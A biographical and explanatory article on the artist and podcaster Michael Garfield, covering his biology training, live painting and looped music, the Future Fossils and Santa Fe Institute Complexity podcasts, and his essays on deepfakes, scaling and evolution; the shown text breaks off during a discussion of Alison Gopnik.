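# Michael Garfield: From Paleontology and Art to the Complexity Podcast and Conversations on AI

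## Training in biology and early work in art, music and writing

Michael Garfield is an American artist, musician, writer and podcaster who trained in evolutionary biology and now works mainly on artificial intelligence (AI) and human agency. He finished a biology degree at the University of Kansas around 2005, began painting live at concerts in 2007, and was writing about machine intelligence by 2009. In 2016 he started the podcast Future Fossils. From 2019 to 2023 he produced and hosted Complexity, the podcast of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), an independent research centre in New Mexico. He then joined an AI company spun out of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to *Writing & Speaking*, the career summary on his website, he chose to leave the company. He now runs Humans On The Loop, a series of essays and conversations about agency in an age of automation.

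### The biology degree and the word "paleontologist"

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) specialises in complexity science, the study of systems such as ant colonies, markets and cities, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part explains. Garfield first encountered it at eleven in Michael Crichton's novel *The Lost World* (1995), in which the mathematician Ian Malcolm lectures at SFI on evolutionary arms races and catastrophe. He told this story to SFI's president, David Krakauer, in *Michael Garfield & David Krakauer on Evolution, Information, and Jurassic Park*, his farewell episode at the institute. Krakauer introduced him as a former scientific illustrator with a degree in ecology and evolution and a long-standing interest in paleontology.

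Garfield usually goes by "paleontologist-futurist", but his degree was not in paleontology, and his own list of more than one hundred writings includes no research paper on fossils. Hollyhock's speaker biography, *Michael Garfield*, credits him with contributions to peer-reviewed publications, though other accounts suggest that he did not contribute as an author. The profile site me.sh, in *Michael Garfield*, mentions artwork in scientific publications, and Garfield writes in *Michael Garfield's Music* that researchers studied his music for papers in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* and the proceedings of EVA London, a conference on electronic art.

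Garfield's illustration is his closest work to paleontology. In *Visual Artist*, he traces his painting style to his training as an illustrator and notes that the University of Kansas Natural History Museum has shown his art, but he does not name the specimens he drew or the papers that used the drawings. *New Modality Contributor*, a profile in the magazine The New Modality, explains his title most accurately. It describes him as a multimedia artist who grounds talk about the future in the study of "Big History", history on the scale of the cosmos and of life. The title refers to a way of looking at the future, backed by an undergraduate education in evolution, rather than to a research career.

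### When is it worth combining signals?

In a seminar on animal communication during his last semester at Kansas, Garfield read a paper that set the direction of much of his later work, *The evolution of syntactic communication* (Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, 2000), published in *Nature*. In it, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his co-authors tried to explain why humans build messages out of reusable parts when other animals mostly use one signal for one whole situation.

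Suppose members of a group benefit from telling one another about events, and every event pairs an object with an action, such as a lion running or a zebra sleeping. They could use a separate word for each event, or they could use syntax, with a noun for each object, a verb for each action and a rule for joining them.

Nowak and colleagues treated words much as epidemiologists treat infections. A word survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to an average of more than one other person over a lifetime. That average, the word's reproductive ratio R, is the number of chances a person gets to learn words, multiplied by the probability of remembering a word after one chance and by how often that word comes up. When R is above 1, the share of the population that knows the word settles at 1 − 1/R.

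The third quantity limits vocabulary because people have only so much time to talk, so each new word makes the old ones rarer and harder to learn. With 2,000 learning chances per lifetime and a one-in-ten probability of remembering, a population can maintain at most 200 words. Those words can describe 200 events if each stands for a whole event, but if half are nouns and half are verbs, they can form 100 × 100 = 10,000 sentences, including some nobody has heard before.

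The larger capacity that syntax provides only helps a group that has enough to talk about. With two animals and two actions there are four events, and either system needs four words to cover them. Syntax then saves no words, as Stumpf pointed out in *Language's place in nature*, and speakers must also remember each word's grammatical role. The model's equations show how the balance between the two systems shifts. The figures below are based on the same 2,000 chances and one-in-ten memory, and on the assumptions that all events are equally common and that nouns and verbs are as easy to remember as event words.

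| Objects and actions | Events that actually occur | People who know a given event's own word | People who know both its noun and its verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 98% | 97% |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 50% | 85% |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 90% | 85% |

When there are a hundred events to describe, a word for any single event comes up so rarely that half the population never learns it, while the twenty nouns and verbs come up constantly. But if only twenty of the hundred combinations ever happen (lions run and sleep, say, but never swim, fly or dig), separate words for whole events do better again. The advantage of syntax therefore depends on how freely nouns and verbs combine, not on the size of the vocabulary alone. When there are as many nouns as verbs, natural selection favours syntax once each word takes part in more than three events worth mentioning, and the threshold rises if syntactic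 words are harder to remember. Below it, selection favours the simpler system, which may be why so few species have anything like grammar.

Garfield told Krakauer that he saw at once that the mathematics also applied to the origins of multicellular life and of complex societies. Biologists class both as major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combine into a new kind of individual, as when single cells formed multicellular bodies. A body makes many organs from a limited set of cell types, just as a city makes many enterprises from a limited set of trades, so perhaps these arrangements also become worthwhile only past some threshold of variety.

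This is an analogy, though, and Nowak and colleagues modelled only speakers and learners. To apply the result to cells, someone would have to specify what corresponds to a word, what it means for a cell to "learn" one, and what replaces the limit on talking time. Garfield had a good question for a doctorate in 2005, but his list of writings contains no journal article that specifies these things.

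### Turned away in 2005

Garfield looked for a place to work on a theory that would cover evolution in general and include living things as observers, decision-makers and communicators. By his account, every adviser he approached that year told him that nobody would let a graduate student take on such a large project. He then wrote to SFI to ask what to do. He recalled in the Santa Fe Institute episode that the staff told him he was too old for the undergraduate programme, that the institute had no graduate programme, and that he lacked a doctorate, "so sorry kid".

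Garfield now thinks the advisers balked because complexity research requires a tolerance of uncertainty that many scientists of the time lacked. He may be right, but he remembers them objecting to the project's size, which is a reasonable worry about a thesis someone has to finish in a few years. Only his side of these exchanges is on record. In about 2018, Garfield asked Krakauer whether he knew Nowak's work, and learned that the paper he had read at Kansas was a follow-up to one Krakauer had written with Nowak on the evolution of language.

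Garfield did his graduate study at John F. Kennedy University in California, where he studied integral theory, the American writer Ken Wilber's attempt to fit science, psychology, art and spirituality into one framework. Wilber sorts accounts of anything by whether they describe it from the inside or the outside, and as an individual or as part of a group. In this framework, a brain scan and a diary entry can both be true of the same moment, and neither replaces the other. me.sh lists Garfield's qualification as a graduate certificate. His four papers from the university include *Evolving An Integral Biology* and *Integral Time & Causality*. In 2008 he recorded a conversation with Wilber about art.

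Biologists had told Garfield to think smaller, so it is easy to see why he was drawn to integral theory, which allowed synthesis on the largest scale. It was also much harder to test, since a framework that finds a place for every perspective is hard to prove wrong, whereas Nowak's model yields a number that could turn out wrong. Garfield kept the pluralism and was never fully comfortable with one master framework. Around 2020 he told The New Modality that he had practised "epistemic non-monogamy" for almost fifteen years, using science, art, philosophy and psychology as separate lenses on a reality that no single discipline can handle. He had also taken his doctoral project to the festival circuit, saying in the same interview that he had spent fourteen years as a speaker and performer looking for a unifying theory of major evolutionary transitions.

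### Paint pens and looped guitar

Garfield began painting in public in the autumn of 2007, in the underground music scene of Boulder, Colorado. Live painters make a picture at a concert while the band plays. Garfield used paint pens, markers filled with paint, which suit the fine line of a scientific illustrator better than brushes do. The exhibition programme Gallery With A Cause credits him with a reputation as "possibly the world's only specialist" in the technique. It also lists five years as art director of the Sonic Bloom festival in Colorado, two in the same post at Wakarusa in Arkansas, and residencies in cities from Phoenix to New Orleans.

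The pictures resemble natural history plates for organisms that do not exist. Garfield calls them a field guide to the inhabitants of "hyperspace", his word for the world of visionary experience, and he builds the images from many small repeated strokes. Michael Schwartz, an art professor at Georgia Regents University, singled out the painting *Fire Flower* for combining the spirit of scientific illustration with the energy of musical vibration. Garfield has also said that his conversations with concertgoers at the easel mattered as much to him as the canvas, which he calls the "fossil" of the process. His interest in those conversations helps explain why he later turned to interviewing.

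His music also began with modest equipment. At a 2013 festival, according to Luminaria's *Michael Garfield* (2013), his only sound sources were an acoustic guitar and his voice. He ran both through a bank of effects units, turning knobs and pressing buttons with his toes as he played. The basic device is the looper, which repeats a recorded phrase while the player adds another on top, so one person can build up the sound of a band.

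Garfield's early release *Daylighting* has five improvisations in twenty minutes, recorded at a conference on psychedelic science. *Sci-fi psycho-Western psychedelic improv from Michael Garfield*, a review in the Denver weekly Westword, likened it to the collaborations of Robert Fripp and Brian Eno. Westword found the follow-up, *Undergrowth*, a little livelier. Its second review, *More free deep-space Western weirdness from Michael Garfield*, mentions a version of the track "Conglomerate" with a voiceover about evolution and the structure of bodies and minds. In *Michael Garfield*, a review of the two-disc album *A Million Anniversaries*, Keeven heard Indian, Middle Eastern and Spanish elements and found the music by turns intense, relaxing and "mind-numbing". After moving to Austin, Texas, Garfield founded Loopers' Night, a group improvisation residency. Hersh wrote about two pieces from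 it, "Transparent" and "The Weirder Half", for the music site The Untz. Nicole Taylor plays viola on the second.

*Exaptation of the Guitar*, one of Garfield's early essays on music, takes its title from a term that the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined in 1982. An exaptation is a trait that evolved in one context and later took on a new function, as when feathers that evolved for insulation became useful for flight. In the Santa Fe Institute episode, Garfield named exaptation among his most central concepts and concluded from it that the inventor of a tool cannot imagine every use other people will find for it. A guitarist, for example, can use the instrument as a drum kit and a string section.

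### Writing about machine intelligence before 2016

Garfield began writing about AI through transhumanism, a movement that aims to use technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their present limits. He wrote several pieces for the movement's magazine, *h+* (short for "humanity plus"), which Big Think (2009) called the voice of "the singularity", the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human understanding. The best documented of these pieces is *The Psychedelic Transhumanists* (2009), in which he arranged transcripts and letters into an imaginary round table of thinkers influenced by psychedelic drugs, including Timothy Leary, Terence McKenna and the philosopher David Pearce.

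He wrote that these thinkers broadly agreed with other transhumanists that machine intelligence would emerge, but disagreed with them about what a mind is. Most writers on the singularity, he said, treated experience as a by-product of physical processes and left themselves out of their own forecasts. His panel held that mind and matter are two dimensions of one reality, so a picture of the future has to include how it feels from within. They also doubted that anyone would control the outcome, because each technical attempt at mastery adds to a complexity that is already out of control, and because the body and the unconscious can't be fully planned for.

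Garfield conceded that such arguments are "not necessarily subject to the conventional scientific method", and added that they are not easy to refute. The second point follows fairly directly from the first. His introduction gives no date for machine intelligence, no mechanism and no test that would distinguish his panel's view from its rival. The doubt about control is stronger because it does not depend on any theory of consciousness. Someone who thinks the mind is nothing more than the brain at work can still accept that technical fixes create new problems.

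In 2011 he recorded a conversation with the cultural historian William Irwin Thompson, which Big Think published as *A.I, Angels, & Mass Extinctions*. The title links AI to the mass extinctions of the fossil record, and Garfield lists a separate Big Think essay on what people can learn from them. He also debated the singularity with the writer Cadell Last for Reality Sandwich, a web magazine of psychedelic culture.

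By May 2016, when he spoke at the Moogfest music and technology festival in North Carolina, he had added a positive proposal to his doubts. He argued that Western culture had long pictured people as machines and would do better to picture them as ecologies, or communities of interdependent lives. He asked how designers might then build machines and social systems that respect the "organic wisdom" of bodies, seas and forests. The talk's published summary does not describe what such a machine would do differently.

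Garfield also recorded conversations with other people. His website has nine of them, from 2008 to 2014, under the heading "Before Future Fossils". One is a 2014 panel on complexity, culture and consciousness that included the pathologist Neil Theise and the critic Erik Davis.

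## The Future Fossils podcast and the essays around it

Future Fossils grew out of the talking Garfield did at concerts and festivals. In an April 2021 interview with the transcription company Podscribe, he recalled finding on stage that he could speak as well as play music, and said people soon asked him to record interviews with others. He started the show with his friend Evan Snyder, an electronic musician who performs as Skytree.

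The two released their first episode, *1 - Chronos (Time as Geometry)* (2016), on 21 May 2016. They spent an hour discussing whether time has a shape. Some cultures picture it as an arrow, others as a circle or a helix, and the hosts wondered whether a single, more complex shape could contain all three. The episode notes call the attempt foolish and invite listeners to imagine themselves as future archaeologists digging through the digital remains of modern culture, hence the podcast's name. The stated purpose was to get people ready "for living in a wilder future than we can imagine".

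Garfield's summary of his work for the Plutopia News Network helps explain why anyone would need such preparation. He compared the internet to a psychedelic that the whole world had taken at once, and the current crisis to the anxiety of a trip that might still go badly. He told Podscribe that listeners should take from the show a habit of staying flexible about how they know things.

Most episodes are long conversations with one guest, followed by a reading list. Play Podcasts' *Humans On The Loop*, a directory page under the show's present name, gives a total of 265 episodes by May 2026, or roughly 360 hours, with a median length of 78 minutes. The busiest year was 2018, with 50 episodes. Another directory page, Pod Engine's *FUTURE FOSSILS*, gives a total of 271 by 17 August 2026.

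The size of the audience is harder to establish. Garfield says Future Fossils and the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity podcast have "millions of downloads" between them, but the share of each is unknown. Pod Engine recorded 304,764 YouTube views as of September 2025 and 244 ratings on Apple's American store, averaging 4.9 out of 5. The show's newsletter had over 8,000 subscribers in June 2026, according to Garfield's page for it. These numbers are respectable for an independent programme with no advertising budget, but well short of a mass audience.

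### Who pays, and how many listeners are enough

Garfield released most episodes for free and asked listeners to support him through Patreon, where fans make regular payments to creators. Patrons got extras, such as the second half of a conversation with the biologist Stuart Kauffman. By spring 2024 he was also taking subscriptions through the newsletter service Substack. In the Apple Podcasts listing for *FUTURE FOSSILS* from that time, he offered subscribers private chat channels and "secret" episodes, and asked everyone else to consider donating, buying a painting or some music, or buying a book through the show's online shop. Some listeners volunteered to edit transcripts, and Podscribe said that Garfield was the only client it had seen recruit volunteers from his audience for this work.

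In the same 2021 interview, Garfield explained why he had opened a chat server on Discord, away from Facebook. He said he no longer thought it ethical to grow a podcast or a company as large as possible, because "there's more than one bottom line". He also said that people wanted small "digital campfires", where the most heartfelt conversations happened.

About a year earlier he had seemed to want the opposite. When The New Modality asked what help he would ask of the entire world, he answered, "Help me get Future Fossils Podcast out there." He called the show his best effort at being a good ancestor and thought it could be helping many more people.

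The two statements are compatible, since someone can want more listeners without wanting as many as possible. He explained his caution in the earlier interview, where he worried about network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so the biggest services get bigger, and wealth and power collect in few hands. He added that economies of scale lead to monopolies and hold back innovation.

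It is less clear what the principle required of him. He named no size at which a podcast becomes too big, and a show without a promotional budget was unlikely to reach one. He also remained interested in rank. In spring 2025 his newsletter's description cited the directory Feedspot's ranking of the show as second among the world's futurist podcasts.

### Conversations with guests

Despite its name, Future Fossils has had few paleontologists as guests. Garfield noted this when he introduced episode 216, with Jingmai O'Connor, who studies early birds at the Field Museum in Chicago. His guests come more often from philosophy, technology, religion and the study of complex systems. An episode with David Krakauer led to Garfield's job at the Santa Fe Institute.

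Erik Davis, a guest in November 2018, represents the show's countercultural side. He is a critic with a doctorate in religious studies, best known for *Techgnosis*, a book on myth and magic in the information age. *Future Fossilizing* (Davis, 2018) lists "weird figments, cybernetic consciousness, and 're-animism'" among the subjects he and Garfield discussed. Animism is the belief that animals, rivers and objects have a life or spirit of their own. Garfield argued that strange experiences had moved from the margins of society to its centre, and that Davis had become a useful guide because he had studied those margins for thirty years.

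Garfield and Davis hardly differed. Garfield said he listened to Davis's podcast more than any other, and Davis called Garfield one of his favourite millennial thinkers. Garfield contrasted Davis with the Californian scene of the 1990s that Davis came from, the circle of Terence McKenna and Timothy Leary, and said Davis now took a "profoundly different stance".

Stuart Kauffman, who helped found complexity science with his work on how order arises without a designer, came on the podcast in 2019 to discuss what life is. Garfield's notes to episode 125 lay out Kauffman's argument, which starts from the physics term "ergodic". An ergodic system, given enough time, passes through all the states open to it. Kauffman argued that the universe does not, and that most possible complex things will never exist. For example, a protein made of 200 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, has about 10^260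 possible sequences. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, far too few to make them all, so which ones exist depends on history.

At any moment, what already exists allows a limited set of next steps, which Kauffman calls the adjacent possible. Nobody can list these steps beforehand, because nobody can compute every use of a thing. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint tins and wedges doors, and each new object around it adds uses. Since organs gain new uses in the same way, Kauffman concluded that there are "no laws whatsoever for the evolution of the biosphere".

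According to the notes, Kauffman corrected Garfield for conflating niche construction with niche propagation. In niche construction, organisms alter their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, while in niche propagation, living things open up ways of life for others.

Underlying the conversation was a larger disagreement about whether evolution has laws. Garfield had spent years looking for a general theory of major evolutionary transitions, and Kauffman was telling him that there are "no laws whatsoever". That claim is too strong. Martin Nowak's model of syntax, which had started Garfield on his search, predicts when selection will favour grammar, once someone has specified the objects, the actions and the cost of learning. Kauffman's argument applies to specifying those inputs. A theory of the kind Garfield wanted could predict what follows from a given set of parts, but not which parts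 evolution will produce next.

AI was a subject of the podcast long before Garfield made it his main work. Episode 14 was about *Westworld*, the television series about theme-park androids that become conscious. In episode 206, also from before 2024, Garfield and Scout Rainer Wiley discussed AI versus "BS jobs", or pointless work. His position is easiest to follow in episode 217, from early 2024. One guest, Gregory Landua, had co-founded Regen Network, which tries to direct finance and computing towards restoring land. The other, the machine learning engineer Speaker John Ash, had left a job in financial technology in protest at the profit motive and was building what he called a democratic language model.

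Both guests held that AI and blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls, could help repair damage to the living world. Garfield wrote that it had taken him a while to accept this. He had followed blockchain closely for years and advised some start-ups, but told The New Modality that he was never an evangelist and distrusted people set on decentralising everything. Even after changing his mind, he still thought that tools tend to do harm when the system around them is unjust. That concern is central to the proposal. If ownership and incentives decide what a model does, a democratic model has to survive in the same market as the others, and designing it with good intentions does not ensure that it can.

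Open disagreement like this is uncommon on the show. When Garfield and the scientist Sam Arbesman disagreed in 2025 about how far computer code resembles magic, Garfield advertised the disagreement in the notes as a "tiny bit of friction". He generally interviews people whose work he admires, so the episodes are better for drawing out ideas than for testing them.

### *How To Live in the Future*

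The notes to the first episode also point to the opening part of an essay series, *How To Live in the Future*. Garfield gave a talk with the same title at Boom Festival in Portugal in August 2016, which he later released as episode 129. Each essay's title is its one claim about the future: "The Future is a Place", "The Future is Both True & False", "The Future Acts Like You".

Part four, "The Future is Exapted/Remixed", returns to exaptation, the idea behind his early guitar essay. Feathers are only one example. Bone, as Nautilus recounts, may have begun as a mineral store in sea creatures and only later supported bodies on land, and the penguin's flipper was first a wing. Knowing the original function would not have let an observer predict the later one in either case.

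Garfield applies the idea to culture, where the equivalent is the remix, and he listed the essay as further reading for the Kauffman episode. If new things come mostly from unplanned uses of old ones, a forecast based on a technology's intended purpose will miss much of what the technology does. Someone who wants to live well in such a future would do better to watch for odd uses than to rely on one prediction.

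This is a sound argument against confident forecasting, but it has a limitation that Garfield's title leaves out. Almost any outcome counts as exaptation after the fact, so readers can't use the concept to work out which odd use to watch for. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect, because natural selection has no foresight, whereas engineers can look for second uses and build things that are easy to repurpose. Nautilus draws this lesson when it recommends designing for "exaptability".

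The book has not appeared. Mixed Mental Arts (2018), a podcast on which Garfield was a guest that January, already called it "upcoming", and Garfield's website still describes it as "forthcoming" and "in press" with the publisher Integral Imprint. He has continued to publish the essays one at a time in his newsletter, including "The Future Is Noisy" in May 2025 and "The Future Is Disgusting" that October. He has also used the book's title for a five-week online course.

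### When recordings stop settling arguments

In these years, Garfield examined deepfakes more closely than any other technology. Deepfakes are video or sound recordings, fabricated by machine learning, that show a real person doing or saying something they never did. He wrote about them for the blog of the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, and gave a talk there called "Deepfakes & The Archaic Revival". Garfield dates the talk to May 2020, while the Long Now Foundation's *Ignite Talks 02020* (2020) gives a recording date of 20 October. Speakers had five minutes and twenty slides, which advanced automatically every fifteen seconds.

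Garfield argued that modernity rests largely on an "epistemic backstop" of recordings that people can trust. The phrase also appears in the title of the philosopher Regina Rini's 2020 paper, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*. Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, and a recording can show that a witness lied or misremembered. Even a recording nobody plays helps, because people speak more carefully when it might contradict them. Once convincing fakes are easy to make, a liar can produce a false recording or dismiss a real one, so people have less reason to be careful.

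Beyond the loss of evidence, Garfield argued that popular visions of the future project forward a brief period when the West could agree on what was real. He said that fakes and forensics were now in an arms race, social media was dividing people, and machine learning was creating problems for the scientific method. He suggested that the idea of a single future that everybody is heading towards might no longer be useful. McKenna had used the phrase "archaic revival" for a return to older ways of life, and Garfield had told Podscribe that the pre-modern and postmodern worlds have important symmetries.

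Garfield had already imagined the result in fiction. *An Oral History of The End of “Reality”* (Garfield, 2017) describes a society that loses trust in sound first and in sight soon after. Musicians had hoped that synthesis would free them from the limits of physical instruments, but advertisers use it to speak in the voices of people's lovers. Courts stop admitting audio. Microphones begin to log their recordings on blockchains, but too late, because people already find it easier to disbelieve everything than to check each item. Eventually they stop asking whether a claim is true and instead ask who is making it, how sure anyone is of it and what has been left out.

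When Garfield reposted the story on 5 November 2025, he added in a note that "we're living through it now". He had made a similar prediction in January 2024, in the notes to an episode on collective fact-checking. He wrote that the year was very likely to "feel like the end of reality" for many people, and named fair presidential elections among the things at stake.

Parts of this came true. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice, and the telecom company that carried the calls later paid $1 million. In Britain that summer, people accused a real parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention, the reverse problem one would expect from Rini's argument. Yet voters could still find out who had won the elections. A Lawfare podcast on deepfakes covers what did and did not happen in that year's votes, and then remedies that depend less on technology.

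Courts have not given up on recordings either. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfaked video of a witness. The case counts against the story's prediction, but the fake was poor, and the same scrutiny might have missed a better one.

Garfield's argument is weakest where it moves from recordings to modern society as a whole. Courts, newspapers and scientific academies are older than the phonograph, and photographers were doctoring pictures in the nineteenth century. Even a genuine tape has always needed someone to vouch for where it came from. Investigators dealt with the Biden calls by tracing who had sent them, and didn't have to judge by ear whether the voice was real. Deepfakes make that work more frequent and more expensive, which is a serious loss, and will hurt people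 without the time or money for it most, but it is a much smaller loss than the end of agreement about reality.

Garfield's view is less bleak than his titles. The story ends with butterflies, cuckoos and leaf-shaped insects that lived by deception long before cameras existed, and in his 2025 note he promises essays on why he is not as frightened as his readers might be. In *Rewilding Reality in the Age of Deepfakes, AI, & Epistemic Collapse*, a conversation from the same season, Damiani credits him with mapping possible responses as well as dangers. One response in the story is a new interest in handwriting, film negatives and meeting in person. In May 2026 Garfield invited his members to a live call titled "Unscripted real-time conversation is the topsoil of a thriving culture", although people in his story can also fake one another's voices in real time.

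## Hosting the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity podcast

Garfield made contact with SFI through Future Fossils thirteen years after the institute turned him away. A friend had suggested he interview Geoffrey West, a physicist and former SFI president who studies how animals, cities and companies change with size. Garfield recalled in the farewell episode that SFI's communications manager replied that West was sick of talking about the subject and offered Krakauer, the current president, instead. Krakauer broke in to say that West never tires of it.

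Garfield published the interview as *75 - David Krakauer (Thinking Interplanetary with The Santa Fe Institute)*, though he remembered it as episode 76. Krakauer came to discuss the InterPlanetary Project, a mixture of conference, festival and research programme about extending civilisation beyond Earth. He and Garfield asked whether researchers in fields like AI might do better to approach the biggest goals indirectly, through modest projects. They also discussed what people miss when they treat humanity's problems as software engineering.

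Garfield played music at the first InterPlanetary Festival in 2018. SFI had a vacancy, and he got the job after what he called three gruelling months of interviews. He stayed for about four and a half years.

### The job and the show

Podcast Engineering School's *Michael Garfield, Host of Complexity* lists Garfield's job at SFI as social media strategist and podcast producer, while a later profile, *Michael Garfield, Paleontologist-Futurist*, lists it as "Digital Media Strategist". He told Podscribe that he had built SFI's social media presence from scratch and used it to promote the podcast without paying for advertising.

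Complexity started in October 2019 as a weekly programme, according to Complexity Digest's *Complexity, a podcast by SFI*, and later became fortnightly. Garfield recorded guests remotely through Squadcast, edited in the music program Ableton Live, and removed noise and echo with plug-ins. He dropped a microphone off at Scott Ortman's house for Ortman's episode. He prepared by reading his guests' papers, often quoted the papers to them, and published long reading lists with the transcripts. In 2020 he made a ten-part series on Covid-19, from which he concluded that people were "awakening to the realities of being networked individuals".

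On the programming podcast Greater Than Code, Garfield described working between SFI's researchers and far more enthusiasts than the small institute could answer. He thought SFI had to insulate itself to do original work, but he also felt the drawbacks. Physicists from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had founded the institute to study questions with no use in national defence. Garfield wondered what would be to SFI what SFI had been to Los Alamos, and was helping to organise a group to study questions that universities consider taboo, such as whether the self is really separate from others.

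### Prediction and understanding

In the first episode, Krakauer set out a contrast that Garfield returned to for the rest of the series. Krakauer said science has done best with very regular systems, such as crystals, and very random ones, such as gases. Living things, markets and societies fall in between. They have too much structure to average away and are too irregular to be described by a few exact laws.

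Krakauer saw two responses to this middle ground. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, packs the complexity into a huge model and predicts precisely, but nobody can follow how the model makes its predictions. Complexity science looks for the scale at which a simple theory becomes possible. Its predictions are worse, but it can explain why a system behaves as it does. Krakauer compared the two to Cain and Abel, and said the brothers would have to get along this time. In the episode notes, which Aldrich (2019) reposted in *David Krakauer on The Landscape of 21st Century Science*, SFI presented them as different kinds of science for different kinds of problems.

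Deborah Gordon's research on ants, the subject of episode 65, shows why an explanation can be useful even when a model predicts well. When Gordon began in the 1980s, most biologists assumed that each ant had a fixed job, so a colony with more foragers would forage more. Gordon found that ants change jobs. When food is plentiful, encounters between harvester ants draw workers from other tasks into foraging. A neural network trained on a year of film of one colony might forecast the number of foragers the next day better than Gordon could. But its forecast could fail badly in a drought unlike anything on the film, while Gordon would still know which encounters to watch.

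Prediction and explanation are less cleanly divided than the story of two brothers suggests. Newton's mechanics does both, and researchers can experiment on a trained network to find out how it works, much as Gordon does with a colony. An SFI lecture on Complexity Explorer, the institute's teaching site, includes the claim that machine learning predicts well only "within a very circumscribed range", but general-purpose language models have made that claim harder to defend. Krakauer's main point holds despite both objections. A correct forecast doesn't tell people what would happen if they intervened, and those who rely on forecasts may stop trying to find out.

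Garfield saw all this as support for pluralism, a view he already held. He said in the farewell episode that there would be no "one ring to rule them all" and recalled Krakauer telling new researchers to act as if a unified theory existed without believing in it.

### Where new strategies come from

Garfield's question from his student days about the origins of complexity came up again with the economist Brian Arthur, who described a simulation Kristian Lindgren ran around 1991. Lindgren had computer strategies play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Winning strategies reproduced and losing ones died out. Occasionally a strategy mutated so that it could remember more of its opponent's past moves.

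The game never settled. One strategy would dominate for a long time, until a mutant with a longer memory displaced it. The leading strategy did poorly against copies of itself and depended on exploiting weaker strategies, so some of those survived. Arthur called the result "paleontological economics", and Garfield saw it as an arms race in which agents keep becoming more intelligent as they try to guess what others will do.

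Krakauer was more careful, saying that biologists have good mathematics for how a new trait spreads but not for how it first appears, because anyone who writes equations has to specify in advance what can vary. Lindgren's simulation has this limitation, since strategies could evolve longer memories but the game they played was fixed. Stuart Kauffman had made much the same objection on Future Fossils.

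### Geoffrey West's accelerating treadmill

Garfield eventually interviewed West in a two-part conversation in 2020. In the second part, *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, West argued that modern economies can avoid collapse only by innovating faster and faster. He had been making this argument for at least a decade; the abstract of West (2010), a lecture at Oxford, includes a warning about "fatal singularities".

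The argument starts from how animals and cities change with size. A large animal needs less energy per cell than a small one. As an animal grows, its energy supply therefore increases more slowly than its upkeep, and at some point it stops growing. Cities, by contrast, produce more ideas and wealth per person as they grow, because their residents meet more people. West put the gain at about 15 percent, which corresponds to output growing as the 1.15th power of size. By that rule, a city twice as large produces about 11 percent more per person.

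If that output feeds further growth, the simplest equation is dN/dt = aN^b. Here N is the size of the economy, t is time, a sets the pace and b measures the advantage of being large. When b is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When b is above 1, the growth rate itself rises with size, and N becomes infinite after a finite time,

T = N₀^(1−b) / [a(b − 1)],

where N₀ is the starting size. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Starting from N₀ = 1, with a = 0.02 per year and b = 1.15, T is 1/(0.02 × 0.15), or about 333 years. These values are only illustrative, but they show how long the danger stays out of sight.

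| Years | Size if b = 1 | Size if b = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 11 |
| 200 | 55 | 450 |
| 300 | 403 | 4.6 million |
| 333 | about 780 | growing without limit |

No real economy can become infinite, so something must change first. Critics of Thomas Malthus, and later of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, objected that such forecasts assume everything stays the same, when people innovate. West accepted this. Oil, the car and the computer each changed the conditions of growth and, in his phrase, reset the clock. But the countdown is shorter for a larger economy. With the same a and b, it lasts 236 years from a starting size of 10, 167 years from 100, and 118 years from 1,000. West compared this to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another that accelerates even faster. Eventually, he said, people would have to invent something as important as the internet every eight months,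 then every six.

The result depends heavily on b. If b is 1.05, the first countdown lasts 1,000 years, and if b is 1, it never ends. West also has to assume that a pattern he finds across cities of different sizes will govern the growth of a whole economy for centuries. The equation has no terms for resources or inventions, so it shows that growth can't stay on the same curve, but not whether an economy would then collapse or level off.

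The evidence that breakthroughs are already coming faster is weaker than the scaling data. When West gave the intervals between mainframes, laptops and later information technology, he added, "I'm making up these numbers, actually." Anyone can make the intervals shrink by choosing which inventions to count. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, told Garfield in a later episode that the arrival of railways, steamships and the telegraph between 1820 and 1860 changed daily life more than computing has.

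Garfield had argued against part of West's premise, telling Greater Than Code that systems become less innovative as they grow. He cited research by Douglas Guilbeault in which larger groups were more likely to settle on existing categories. Garfield's and West's claims can both be true, since a big city may produce more inventions per head and still be slow to accept a really new idea. That would make West's problem worse, because his resets depend on such ideas.

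West saw one way out, which was to stop equating innovation with technology. A cultural change might let people live well without endless growth. Donald Trump had overturned political norms in under a year, he said, so perhaps someone like Gandhi or Mandela could improve things just as quickly. He called this the "flaky" part of his thinking.

Garfield found a mathematical form in West's work for a belief he had held since his essays on transhumanism. In the farewell episode, he said that attempts to control technology's side effects with more technology were only amplifying the problem. West's equation doesn't include side effects, so it can't confirm this, though both men doubted that technical fixes alone would be enough.

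### Alison Gopnik on childhood and language models

AI appeared on the show well before ChatGPT. In January 2021 Garfield released an episode with the computer scientist Cris Moore on algorithmic justice, whose notes, in SFI's *COMPLEXITY* listing, question the belief that algorithms are objective. The fullest discussion came two years later, in episode 99, *Alison Gopnik on Child Development, Elderhood, Caregiving, and A.I.*

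Gopnik began by asking why natural selection would favour a human childhood that is so long and takes so many resources. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while humans take until at least fifteen, even in foraging societies. Her answer draws on the trade-off in computer science between exploring and exploiting. A system that uses what it already knows gets good results quickly but may never find something better, while one that keeps searching finds more but gets less done.

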